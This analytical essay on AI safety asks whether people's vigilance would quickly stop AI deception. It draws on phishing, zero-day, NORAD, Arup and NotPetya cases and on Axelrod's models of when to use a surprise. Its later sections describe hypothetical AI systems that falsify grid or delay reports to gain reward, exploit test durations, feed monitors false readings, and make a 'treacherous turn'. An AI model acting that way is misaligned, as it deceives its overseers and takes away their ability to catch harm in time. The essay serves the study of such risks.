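A day is short, which is some comfort to anyone hoping that exploits fail quickly, but that comfort depends on the defences people have already built. Banks, browser makers and email companies share lists of known fakes. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that Google's widely used list caught only 18.4 per cent of the addresses they studied, after an average of 4.5 days.

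### Most of a year for a software flaw

Attacks on software can last far longer. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so no patch or antivirus signature exists for it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for such attacks in records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took flaws that had since become public, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and checked whether any of those files had appeared on a customer's computer before the flaw was disclosed.

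Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months by the time of disclosure, averaging 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds, because the records may not go back far enough to show when attacks on the earliest flaws began. The data also exclude flaws that nobody discovered, so the true average could be longer still.

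The 312 days cover only the time it takes to notice the flaw. After that, the software's maker has to write a patch, and the danger ends only when everyone has installed it. Bilge and Dumitras cite earlier work in which both Microsoft and Apple had left some flaws unpatched 180 days after disclosure. Disclosure can even make things worse for a while. Once a flaw became public, attacks on it increased by as much as 100,000 times, because criminals also learned of it from the announcements. Disclosing a misleading output from an AI system would carry this danger only if other people could copy the trick, but a fake safety certificate or an exploit of a flaw in a widely used simulator might well be easy to copy.

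Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means attackers still typically start about a week before a patch comes out. That is their head start, not the length of the whole attack, so it does not show that the 312 days have shrunk.

The average zero-day attack lasted more than 350 times as long as the average phishing attack. Oest and colleagues measured phishing attacks until the last victim, while Bilge and Dumitras measured zero-day attacks until public disclosure, but this difference cannot explain so large a gap. The better explanation is that phishing is easier to notice. A phishing campaign sends thousands of emails, many recipients recognise them, and some victims lose money and complain. For 15 of the 18 software flaws, attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the zero-day study, and a computer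 under attack may keep working normally. But large attacks can also go unnoticed. Conficker, a worm that spread through one of these flaws, infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

A software attack is not quite a deception in the sense used here, since it works on a program and need not make anyone believe anything. But the owners do wrongly believe that their computers are sound, and, as in the transit case, they keep believing it until somebody looks in the right place. The hidden maintenance costs are more like the software flaw than the phishing email. The design looks fine when a city approves it, and if no reviewer calculates the costs for later years, the city may learn of the problem only when the bills arrive three decades later.

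Phishing and software attacks are imperfect guides to how long an exploit would work for an AI system without human models. Human attackers disguise their traces and replace tricks that stop working. A system with a fixed exploit would do neither, so its exploit ought to work for less time. But defenders have dealt with phishing and software attacks for decades and know roughly what to look for. The first reviewers to see a new kind of misleading railway design would have no list of known tricks to check it against, so they could take longer to catch it.

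## How much harm can be done in one short window?

Suppose the vigilance argument is right that any exploit by a system without a human model fails within hours. The loss still depends on how fast the exploit does harm before it fails and how much of that harm people can repair. A very large loss can happen in that time, and simple arithmetic shows under what conditions it will.

### The arithmetic of a short window

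Let r be the rate of harm per hour, in whatever unit suits the case, such as dollars or wrecked computers. Let T be the length of the window in hours, and u the share of the harm that nobody can undo. A deception can also lead people to take a single step that they cannot take back, such as releasing an organism or launching a missile. Let A be the harm from that step. The lasting loss is then

loss = r × T × u + A

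Learning shortens T but does not limit the rate, the share, or A. The rate depends on how much a system, or the people it has misled, can do in an hour. The share depends on the kind of harm, and A depends on whether anyone is in a position to take such a step because of a false belief.

Suppose an exploit does 1 unit of harm an hour and lasts 21 hours, like the average phishing attack. If nobody can undo any of the harm and no irreversible step adds to it, the loss is 21 units. If a second exploit does 100 units an hour and people catch it ten times faster, after 2.1 hours, the loss is still ten times larger, at 210 units. To reduce it to 21 units, they would have to catch the exploit in under 13 minutes, or catch it after 2.1 hours and undo nine-tenths of the harm.

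An irreversible step is worse, because shortening the window may not help at all. If overseers decide they can tolerate a loss of up to C, rearranging the formula shows that they stay within it as long as T is below (C − A) / (r × u). If A is larger than C, that number is negative and no window is short enough. If the exploit's chance of working the first time, p, is 5 per cent and A is 1,000 units, the expected loss from the irreversible step is 50 units, however well people learn afterwards.

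The formula treats u as fixed, so it slightly understates the value of learning of harm early. People who notice sooner may also be able to undo more. For example, a bank that hears of a fraud within minutes may be able to stop a payment that it could not get back a day later. This helps only when the harm can be undone.

The formula also treats the rate of harm as constant, but some harms spread, so their rate rises. Suppose a fault starts in one machine and the number of faulty machines doubles every 20 minutes. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, the fault has reached 1,024 machines. If people stop it in half that time, it has reached only 32. Halving the window prevents about 97 per cent of the harm, so the vigilance argument is right that speed matters here. But if people take an hour longer than 3 hours and 20 minutes, the fault reaches 8,192 machines.

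### A design that nobody can recall

Imagine an AI system, trained only on chemistry and protein structures, that designs microbes to break down plastic in seawater. Reviewers keep each microbe in a tank of shellfish for thirty days and reject any that kills them. After many rounds, one of the surviving designs kills shellfish after forty days. The system contains no information about how long reviewers watch the tanks. The reviewers approve the microbe, and a ship releases it the next day. Nine days later, a technician finds the shellfish dead in the test tank, which had not yet been emptied.

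From then on, nobody approves a microbe based on a thirty-day test, so the exploit will not work a second time, as step 3 of the vigilance argument predicts. The window lasted about ten days, and the microbe killed nothing in the sea in that time, so r × T × u is zero. The whole loss is in A, and it begins about a month after the deception ends, when everyone knows what is happening but nobody can collect the microbe.

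The transit designs with hidden maintenance costs are a milder case. If somebody finds the costs while the railway is still on paper, the city throws the design away and loses only a few reviewers' salaries. If workers have already dug half the tunnels, the city can still stop, but it has wasted billions. The harm depends on how much the city has built, even when the kind of exploit and the window are the same.

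People seem to check irreversible steps much harder than reversible ones, and probably no real regulator would accept thirty days in a tank. This is a good reason to think that p is low for such steps. But people take this extra care because they know beforehand that the step is irreversible. The vigilance argument relies on what people learn from being fooled, and when the step is irreversible, they learn it too late to prevent the harm.

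How far real events support this is a separate question. In four well-documented events, people acted on a false signal for a short time. These events give some idea of what the terms in the formula look like in practice.

### The false missile attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared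 on the live warning screens. After a four-month investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official account given to President Carter, most of it in a memorandum by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In less than a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The early-warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches to match the display and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Officers held an emergency conference and concluded, less than six minutes after the first alarm, that the attack was not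 real. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives the time as eight minutes, with false data on the screens for three of them.

In response to the alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, though without the president. Brown wrote that nobody had activated any aircraft with nuclear weapons or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contradicts him, reporting that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president. Officials of GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, testified in 1985 that several false warnings in this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

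Nothing that actually happened was irreversible. The planes landed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a secret complaint that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the two governments quarrelled about the wording of the reply. But nobody could have undone a retaliatory launch. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order one. If so, a window of six or eight minutes was about as long as the president would have had to decide.

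Gates also tells a story in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gets a call at three in the morning about 2,200 Soviet missiles. He is a minute from phoning the president when he hears that it is a false alarm. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but the details of the story seem to fit the false alarm of 3 June 1980 better. That one began at about 2:26 a.m., when a faulty chip started writing 2s where NORAD's messages should have had zeros.

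The outcome was good mainly because NORAD's screens were not the only source of information. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor while ground radars tracked the missile itself, so the two relied on different physical effects. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to the other command posts, bypassing NORAD. A simulation running in NORAD's computers could therefore show missiles on a screen without affecting what the satellites detected.

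Procedure helped too, because officers had to go through as many as three conferences before a decision on whether to launch, and only the last included the president. Nobody had ever convened that last conference by the time the two senators wrote. The officers were also used to doubting their instruments. In 1979 they held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have been threats to North America, and nearly all ended at the first stage.

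It is harder to say how much anyone learned. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, which made it unlikely that a test would reach the live screens again. This was a sensible remedy, given that nobody could explain the fault. But seven months after the original alarm, the faulty chip produced false warnings of attack on two days. No fighters took off this time, so people had learned something, though bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

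The 1979 alarm was an error, not a deception. Nobody was trying to mislead the officers, and misleading them was not what kept the false signal going. The signal was convincing only because people had written the simulation to look like an attack. The case is relevant here because it combines a very short window with a very large A.

### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones index fell about 1 per cent, from 14,697 to 14,549 (Silverstein, 2013, *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*). At 1:12 the Associated Press (2013) announced that the tweet was false, and by 1:13 the index had rebounded. Oil prices and government bond yields also dipped and recovered.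 Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes, by which time some 4,000 people had shared the tweet (ABC News, 2013, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*).

The people who mattered most here were traders. The correction came five minutes after the tweet, but the harm per minute was very high because a single sentence moved nearly every American market. Almost none of that harm lasted, because share prices can recover by themselves, unlike much else that people care about. A trader who sold at 1:10 and bought back at 1:13 would have lost money permanently (unless the exchange cancelled the trades), but whoever was on the other side gained the same amount, so u was close to zero for the market as a whole.

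Anyone with access to the agency's own news wire could have independently checked the report in seconds. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false report never appeared on the wire, which other news organisations rely on. The White House also said quickly that the president was fine. But traders sold first and checked afterwards. Officers at NORAD had to confer before they could do anything drastic, while traders could act on a false belief immediately. The check ended the fall in prices but did not prevent it. If the traders had done something they could not reverse, a correction at 1:12 would have come too late.

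The hackers knew whose word traders would trust and what kind of news would frighten them. Taking over the account also involved manipulating people, since *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (MPR News, 2013) reports that someone had sent phishing emails to the agency's staff beforehand. The message itself, though, was a very simple, fixed exploit.

### The video call at Arup

The British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to a fraud at its Hong Kong office that came to light in January 2024. An employee in the finance department received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first. The employee put those doubts aside after a video conference with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues,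 and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had used YouTube video and audio of the real people to imitate their voices.

Dezeen reports that the fraud ended when the employee raised the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January and had arrested nobody when they made the case public in early February.

It makes more sense to measure this window in transfers than in hours. The 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million (US$1.7 million). If the employee had asked headquarters after the first, the loss would probably have been about a fifteenth as large, and asking before the first would have prevented it entirely. A phone call to the real chief financial officer, on a number the employee already had, would have worked just as well as recognising the faked video.

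Of the four events, this one gives the most reason to doubt that ordinary wariness is enough protection. The employee was wary of the first message, which looked like phishing, and it did not work by itself. The video call then seemed to provide the confirmation a careful person would want, from several colleagues at once. But the same people controlled the message and the call, so the colleagues' agreement was no better evidence than the original message. Police told reporters that they had never before seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post, so the employee had no earlier case to learn from.

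The fraud depended throughout on knowledge of people. The fraudsters knew who gave orders in the company, whom a finance employee would obey, and what would overcome the employee's doubts. A system with no model of humans could hardly have arranged it. The case is evidence of how much harm one exploit can do, even against a vigilant person, but not that such a system could find the exploit.

The loss was also limited to what one employee could send. Arup said the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations and that nobody had broken into its internal systems, according to MyJoyOnline.

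### The NotPetya update

NotPetya did far more damage than the other events, in a little over three hours. Most of the timeline comes from *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), a US Department of Justice indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. No court has tried the allegations, but Cisco Talos, a security research group that examined the servers, found much the same sequence of events.

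The attackers used M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies relied on to send tax information to the government. Customers' computers regularly checked the maker's server for updates and downloaded them. Prosecutors say the attackers hid code in three of these updates, on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June 2017. The code let them send commands to the customers' computers. Then on 27 June, from about 12:14 p.m. to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, they redirected the update traffic through a server in France and delivered a program that scrambled files and spread by itself to other computers on the same network.

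The attackers deceived people in two ways. First, companies believed they were running an ordinary accounting program, and for 74 days after the first tampered update they had no reason to question that, because the program did them little noticeable harm. By the strict definition, the window opened on 14 April, but almost all the harm came in its last three hours and 17 minutes. That was the only part anybody was likely to learn from, because people learn from harm they can see. The second deception was a ransom note on victims' screens, in which the attackers offered to restore their files for $300 in bitcoin. According to the indictment, the attackers had no way of restoring the files, even for victims who paid.

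The attackers closed the window themselves. Cisco Talos found that they restored the server's settings at 12:33 p.m. UTC, and it saw no new organisation infected after about that time. The three hours therefore reflect how long the attackers wanted the window open, not how quickly people learned of the attack. If they had not restored the settings, the window would presumably have lasted somewhat longer.

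The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of only three victims at nearly $1 billion. A subsidiary of the delivery company FedEx lost about $400 million, and an American drug manufacturer lost more than $500 million. The third victim was Heritage Valley, a hospital system in Pennsylvania that was infected through another organisation's network. It could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, and some of its administrative systems were down for almost a month. The White House called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Estimates of the worldwide cost go as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. At that estimate, each hour of the program's delivery led to about $3 billion in losses, most of which came over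 the following weeks.

People could repair much of the damage, slowly and at great expense. Maersk, the container shipping company, reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while its staff handled about 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand. SecurityWeek reports that the attack cost the company between $250 million and $300 million. The recovery depended on an accident. Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could log in to its network, and no backups of them. NotPetya corrupted all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline just before the attack, as The Cipher Brief describes. Without that power cut, Maersk's u would have been much higher.

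The attackers had studied their targets. Prosecutors say they learned how Ukraine's company identification numbers work and used them to identify the organisations that had downloaded the tampered updates. They also stole an administrator's login and gave some thought to what victims would believe when they wrote the fake ransom note. Still, much of what they needed to know concerned software and networks. They did not have to persuade any customer of anything on 27 June, because customers had long before set their computers to trust the update server. Of the four events, this is the one that a system without a human model could most plausibly imitate, at least in part, though it would have to get control of something that people already trusted.

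NotPetya also closely fits steps 2 and 3 of the vigilance argument, because people learned and the exploit stopped working. Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had "burned a significant capability". They had been able to run any program they liked at the 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses that used M.E.Doc. They lost that ability after one afternoon, but the attack still caused up to $10 billion in damage.

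### Why the losses were so different

None of these events was a global catastrophe. The 1979 alarm involved no deceiver, and officers caught it within minutes. In the other three, the deceivers were people who understood their targets. The events therefore show how much harm can follow once people, or machines they have set to trust a source, act on a false signal, but they cannot show that a system without a model of humans would deceive anyone.

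The length of the window explains little of the difference in harm. The false tweet lasted five minutes before the correction and the missile alarm somewhere between six and eight, but a trader's worst move would have cost money, while a president's could have started a nuclear war. NotPetya spread to new organisations for less than a sixth of the time that an average phishing attack lasts. It did so much damage because a single server reached a large share of the companies in a country at once, and the program then copied itself without human action. To limit such a loss by learning alone, a company would have had to notice, understand and respond in less time than a lunch break might take.

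Reversibility matters at least as much. A price can recover in three minutes, but a computer takes days to rebuild, and a file with no copy is gone. The 1979 case is odd to score because people took only reversible actions in response to a system built to prompt irreversible ones. By the formula, the event was nearly harmless, since A was zero in the end. But that outcome depended on officers rejecting the signal before anyone took the irreversible step, and learning from the alarm afterwards would have been no use if they had not.

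The cases differed most in their independent checks. In 1979 the checks covered the exact thing in question, relied on different physics, and came before the decision. Traders in 2013 had a good check but acted without waiting for it. The Arup employee could have checked with headquarters but did so only after the fifteenth transfer. M.E.Doc's customers seem to have had no independent check, because their computers took updates from a server the attackers controlled and had nothing to compare them with.

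All the checks that worked, including the satellites and the news wire, were in place before the false signals they exposed. A defender of the vigilance argument could reply that people build such checks because of earlier mistakes, which is probably often true. The National Security Archive records that in 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Staff soon recognised the report as false. The mistake did little harm, and it came nineteen years before the simulated attack reached NORAD's screens. Learning from such a mistake can protect people from a later and more dangerous signal, as long as the less harmful mistake comes first.

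## Would the system have to know when to act?

A defender of the vigilance argument can point out that whether the less harmful mistake comes first depends on timing. A brief exploit is catastrophic only if it works at the worst possible moment. If it works on an ordinary day, it does a little damage, people learn from it, and it no longer works when the dangerous day arrives. To recognize the dangerous day, the defender says, a system would have to know about people, such as who is tired and what they are about to decide. A system without a model of humans would act at an arbitrary moment and almost certainly waste its exploit.

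The defender is right that timing matters, because the rate of harm and the size of any irreversible step in the loss formula both depend on when the system acts. Researchers first worked out how much timing matters, and what someone has to know to choose the moment well, in the case of spies.

### When to use a trick that works once

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considered governments that hold a means of surprising a rival, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using it usually risks revealing it. A double agent who has sent the enemy true reports for years can tell one big lie, but the enemy will probably never believe him again. The government therefore has to choose between using the surprise now and saving it for a possibly more important event later. Axelrod notes that historians disagree about whether Britain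 let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it could read their coded messages.

Axelrod illustrated the choice of when to act with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop at any time and collect $3 for each point on the last roll. On average, accepting any first roll makes $7, waiting for a three or more makes $8.25, and holding out for a six loses $3. Axelrod showed that in problems of this kind the best rule is always to act as soon as the stakes reach a certain threshold.

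In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev extended the model to attacks on computers. Their version uses six quantities, and "resource" is their term for the attacker's means of exploiting a weakness.

- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by acting now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but for the future knows only how likely each level is.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will act. (In the loss formula, T was the length of the window, which is unrelated.)
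- G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the attacker does act.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount, w, makes later gains worth less. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Let V be the value of having the resource. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the stakes are high enough, so the attacker acts, gains G(T) on average, and keeps a working resource with probability S. Otherwise the attacker waits and keeps it with probability P. In either case, next year's resource is worth wV today if it survives, so

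V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w (P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per period. The denominator is the rate at which the resource loses value, partly because time passes and partly because using the resource risks losing it. Lowering the threshold raises the numerator, since the attacker acts more often, but it also raises the denominator whenever S is smaller than P.

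### Fast learners are worth waiting for

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a die, w is 0.9, and an unused resource never stops working, so P is 1. If a resource has a one-in-two chance of surviving use, S is 0.5. An attacker who acts only on a roll of four or more acts half the time and gains 5 on average when they do. The numerator is then 2.5, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.225, and V is 7.69. The table gives the value for every threshold. Axelrod and Iliev published the column for S = 0.5, and the other two columns follow from their formula.

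| Act only on a roll of at least | Chance of acting each year | Stakes 1 to 6, S = 0.5 | Stakes 1 to 6, S = 0 | Stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.36 | 3.50 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 7.02 | 3.92 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 67% | 7.50 | 4.29 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 50% | **7.69** | 4.55 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 7.33 | **4.58** | 20.0 |
| 6 | 17% | 5.71 | 4.00 | **21.3** |

When S is 0, everybody learns from a single use, which is what the vigilance argument relies on. The best threshold then rises from 4 to 5. Fast learning still helps the targets, because it lowers the resource's value to the attacker from 7.69 to 4.58, but it also gives the attacker a reason to wait for higher stakes.

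The effect is much stronger when a few events matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with a single use does best to wait for the 32. Waiting is worth 21.3, compared with 10.5 for acting immediately. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a potential target would be mistaken to judge its vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate, because the attacker may be waiting.

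The same logic applies to defending computers by deceiving attackers. *When to Deceive* (2025) analyses when a defender should switch on decoys, such as fake servers, given that the defender can use only a few and that an attacker who recognises one won't be fooled by it again.

Setting P at 1 is less artificial than it looks. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in two popular web browsers. But they also say that Persistence depends on how vigilant the target is, and here overseers have more influence than the vigilance argument implies. Suppose overseers search for unused flaws and find half of them each year, so that P falls to 0.5. With the same skewed stakes and S at 0, the best threshold falls from 32 to 8, and the value from 21.3 to 12.0. Waiting is then hardly better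 than acting at once, so searching beforehand removes most of the incentive to wait that overseers create by learning from the first use.

### Stuxnet and the rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. The worm sped some of them up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them outright. Meanwhile, according to Axelrod's *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack* (2014), it sent the control room readings showing that the centrifuges were running at exactly the correct speed. The worm went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod calls it an American and Israeli attack, although no government had formally taken responsibility when Paulson and Griffin re-examined the case in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*.

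Stuxnet was a careful operation, but it was apparently used early. It relied on four undisclosed software flaws, so Axelrod and Iliev think its Persistence was low, while its Stealth was fairly good. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran had a weapon. All three factors favour early use. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed the programme by only about six months, and engineers seem to have repaired the damage within two.

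Paulson and Griffin also found, using illustrative values, that immediate use was best for something like Stuxnet. When they let future gains vary more widely, it was best in only about 35 per cent of their simulated runs. They identified the best time in each run in hindsight, which no real attacker can do, so I would not put much weight on the percentage.

The false readings at Natanz also help explain why, as Axelrod's 1979 paper suggests, better technology for observing a rival may increase the scope for surprise and deception. People come to rely on an instrument that is usually right, so a false but steady reading reassures them more than no reading would. Better tools for watching an AI system would carry the same risk if the system's outputs could affect what the tools display. This is a reason to keep the tools separate from the system rather than do without them.

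In the case that most favours the defender, the attacker chose badly. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in producing rare earths outside China so that the same threat could not work again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for a much more important dispute, though they admit that second-guessing a nation is always problematic. A government with plenty of knowledge of people used up a powerful resource to free one captain, and the importers learned of a weakness that could have done them far more harm.

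### Would a system without human models wait?

The formula describes a planner that knows the stakes, can hold back, and knows that using the resource will probably spoil it. Suppose a planner instead assumes that a trick works just as well after use as before. For that planner S equals P, so the second term in the denominator disappears, the best threshold is always the lowest one, and it will act at every opportunity.

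This is the model's best support for the defender. Waiting helps the system only because people learn, so a system with no information about how people react has no reason to wait. It might discover from experience that tricks stop working, but it would then have a model of people, if a crude one, and the vigilance argument would no longer apply to it.

Paulson and Griffin complain that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely to measure, and that in a polarised political climate people treat every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model leaves out what an attacker loses if discovered. The vagueness is worse for AI because the stakes in the model are what the attacker gains, whereas overseers care about what people lose. In a war the two go together. But a system that designs microbes may get the same reward whether the microbe is for a laboratory tank or an ocean, and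 if so it has no reason to prefer the ocean.

The defender is right that a system without models of humans is unlikely to lie in wait. But one of its exploits could produce a false signal at a dangerous moment by chance.

### Stakes that show up in physical facts

High-stakes moments often have physical signs that a system can detect. For example, a system that runs a power grid might earn reward for the electricity it delivers. It measures temperature and demand but has no data about people's beliefs. On most days the grid has spare capacity, so the system gains nothing by reporting an overloaded line as safe. In a severe cold spell there is no spare capacity, and the false report lets it deliver more. If the reward reinforces such reports, they will appear mainly in cold spells, when a blackout would do the most harm. The engineers might notice within an hour, but by then the line may have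 failed.

This system's reward and the possible harm both rise with demand, so they are high at the same times even though the system doesn't time its actions. The katydid's clicks work in much the same way.

*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) helps show how much a system can do with cues like this. It models a predator creeping up on a prey animal in a forest. The prey listens and decides whether to be vigilant. The forest sometimes makes noise by itself, and a step taken during that noise reveals nothing to the prey. Whatever the prey believes, the predator gains by stepping whenever there is noise, so the timing of these steps depends only on the forest. When it attacks, though, the predator cannot see whether the prey is vigilant, so it has to guess how the prey responds to what it hears. The predator therefore needs a model of the prey's mind for the final attack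 but not for the approach.

Noor and Payró also found that if the prey starts out unsuspecting, the predator can sometimes do best by moving only when natural noise masks its sound, until it is close enough to attack. The prey then hears exactly what it would hear if it were safe, so even an excellent learner would have no evidence to learn from before the attack.

An obvious weakness of the grid example is that engineers also know cold spells are dangerous. They can see the same physical signs as the system and check its reports more strictly when demand is high. If the system can use a cue without knowledge of people, then people can usually use it too, provided they have thought of it.

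### Faults that only emergencies reveal

Developers test mostly in ordinary conditions, because they have the most data about those. The faults that remain may therefore appear mainly in rare conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has 100 faults that could mislead its overseers, and that 95 appear in ordinary conditions and five only in emergencies. If testing removes 99 per cent of the first group and none of the second, about six faults remain, and five of them appear only in emergencies.

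This is selection by approval again, applied to when a fault appears instead of where. Nobody chose when the system would fail, but testing has removed most of the faults that would have caused the harmless early failure the defender relies on, so that failure is now much less likely. Testing has also made the system far safer overall, so overseers would be foolish to do less of it, but it would be equally foolish to treat a clean record on ordinary days as evidence about a crisis.

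Rare conditions are not always dangerous. A fault that appears only on public holidays, for example, would probably be just a nuisance. The argument depends on emergencies in particular being poorly represented in testing. That is plausible for events like financial crashes, because there have been few of them, but less plausible for storms and equipment failures, which engineers routinely simulate.

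Overseers may also find it harder to reject a false signal in an emergency. Axelrod argued in a note to his 1979 paper that people have to trust something even when the stakes are very high. He was disagreeing with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote that in such cases it can seem that nothing ought to be trusted at all. Grid engineers in a cold spell, for example, cannot reject every reading, because they have to decide which lines to use. If they have a second source, they can trust that. Otherwise they will probably trust the system that has been right all year.

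### Enough attempts, or a long enough window

Even if a system's exploits work at arbitrary moments, one could work at a dangerous moment by chance. The rarer those moments are, the less likely this is. In the example with stakes of up to 32, an attacker acting blindly loses only about half the value. If instead only one moment in a thousand is dangerous, a single exploit has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting one. The attacker would then need about 690 independent exploits for a 50 per cent chance of at least one hit, or about 13,900 if each exploit has only a 5 per cent chance of working.

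That is a lot of exploits, and people would surely learn something general from the first few hundred. For one narrow scientific system, I think the defender wins this part of the argument. The odds change when many organisations receive the same misleading output at once, because if one of them is in a crisis, the exploit is certain to reach it.

With a long window, the system also doesn't need to choose its moment. An exploit that begins at a random time and lasts 21 hours, like the average phishing attack, has roughly one chance in 400 of covering a particular moment in the year, such as the evening peak on the coldest day. An exploit that lasts 312 days, like the average zero-day attack, has an 85 per cent chance. Stuxnet's 17 months would have covered every date on the calendar. If exploits fail within hours, as the vigilance argument claims, the likelihood of bad timing provides real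 protection. That protection mostly disappears for faults like the hidden maintenance costs, which could mislead people for decades.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of an AI that acts at the right moment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the switch from cooperation to betrayal that Rohin Shah said requires a model of people. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tells a story in which trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as their software improves, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, find that it cooperates and shows good judgement, and release it.

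Shah is surely right about the version most readers remember, in which the AI behaves well so that it can strike later. The AI has to know what its overseers would find reassuring. Some of Bostrom's other versions require even more knowledge of people. For example, an AI might deliberately malfunction in a way that leads engineers to draw a reassuring conclusion and trust the next system more, though that system would have similar goals.

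But Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and one of his versions involves no waiting. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be useful. When the AI becomes intelligent enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which it could disempower humanity, nobody can stop it. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, in the sense that being useful was the best method available.

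*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, similarly explains the change mainly by the agent's capabilities. Below some level of capability, the agent does best by cooperating and trading. Above it, the agent can take what it wants by force or resist being shut down. On this account, the timing depends on a change in the agent's own power, and the agent does not have to work out when its overseers are least attentive.

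Bostrom's example still concerns a person's happiness, so it is not quite a case of an AI without human models. The transit system can be one. Suppose the city rewards it for keeping recorded delays low. While it controls only the timetable, it does this by running the trains on time. After two good years, the city also lets it manage the software that records delays, and with further training it learns to change the records, which is easier than preventing delays. The city now believes its railway is punctual when it isn't. The system began changing the records only after two years because it had no access to them before then, not because it was waiting.

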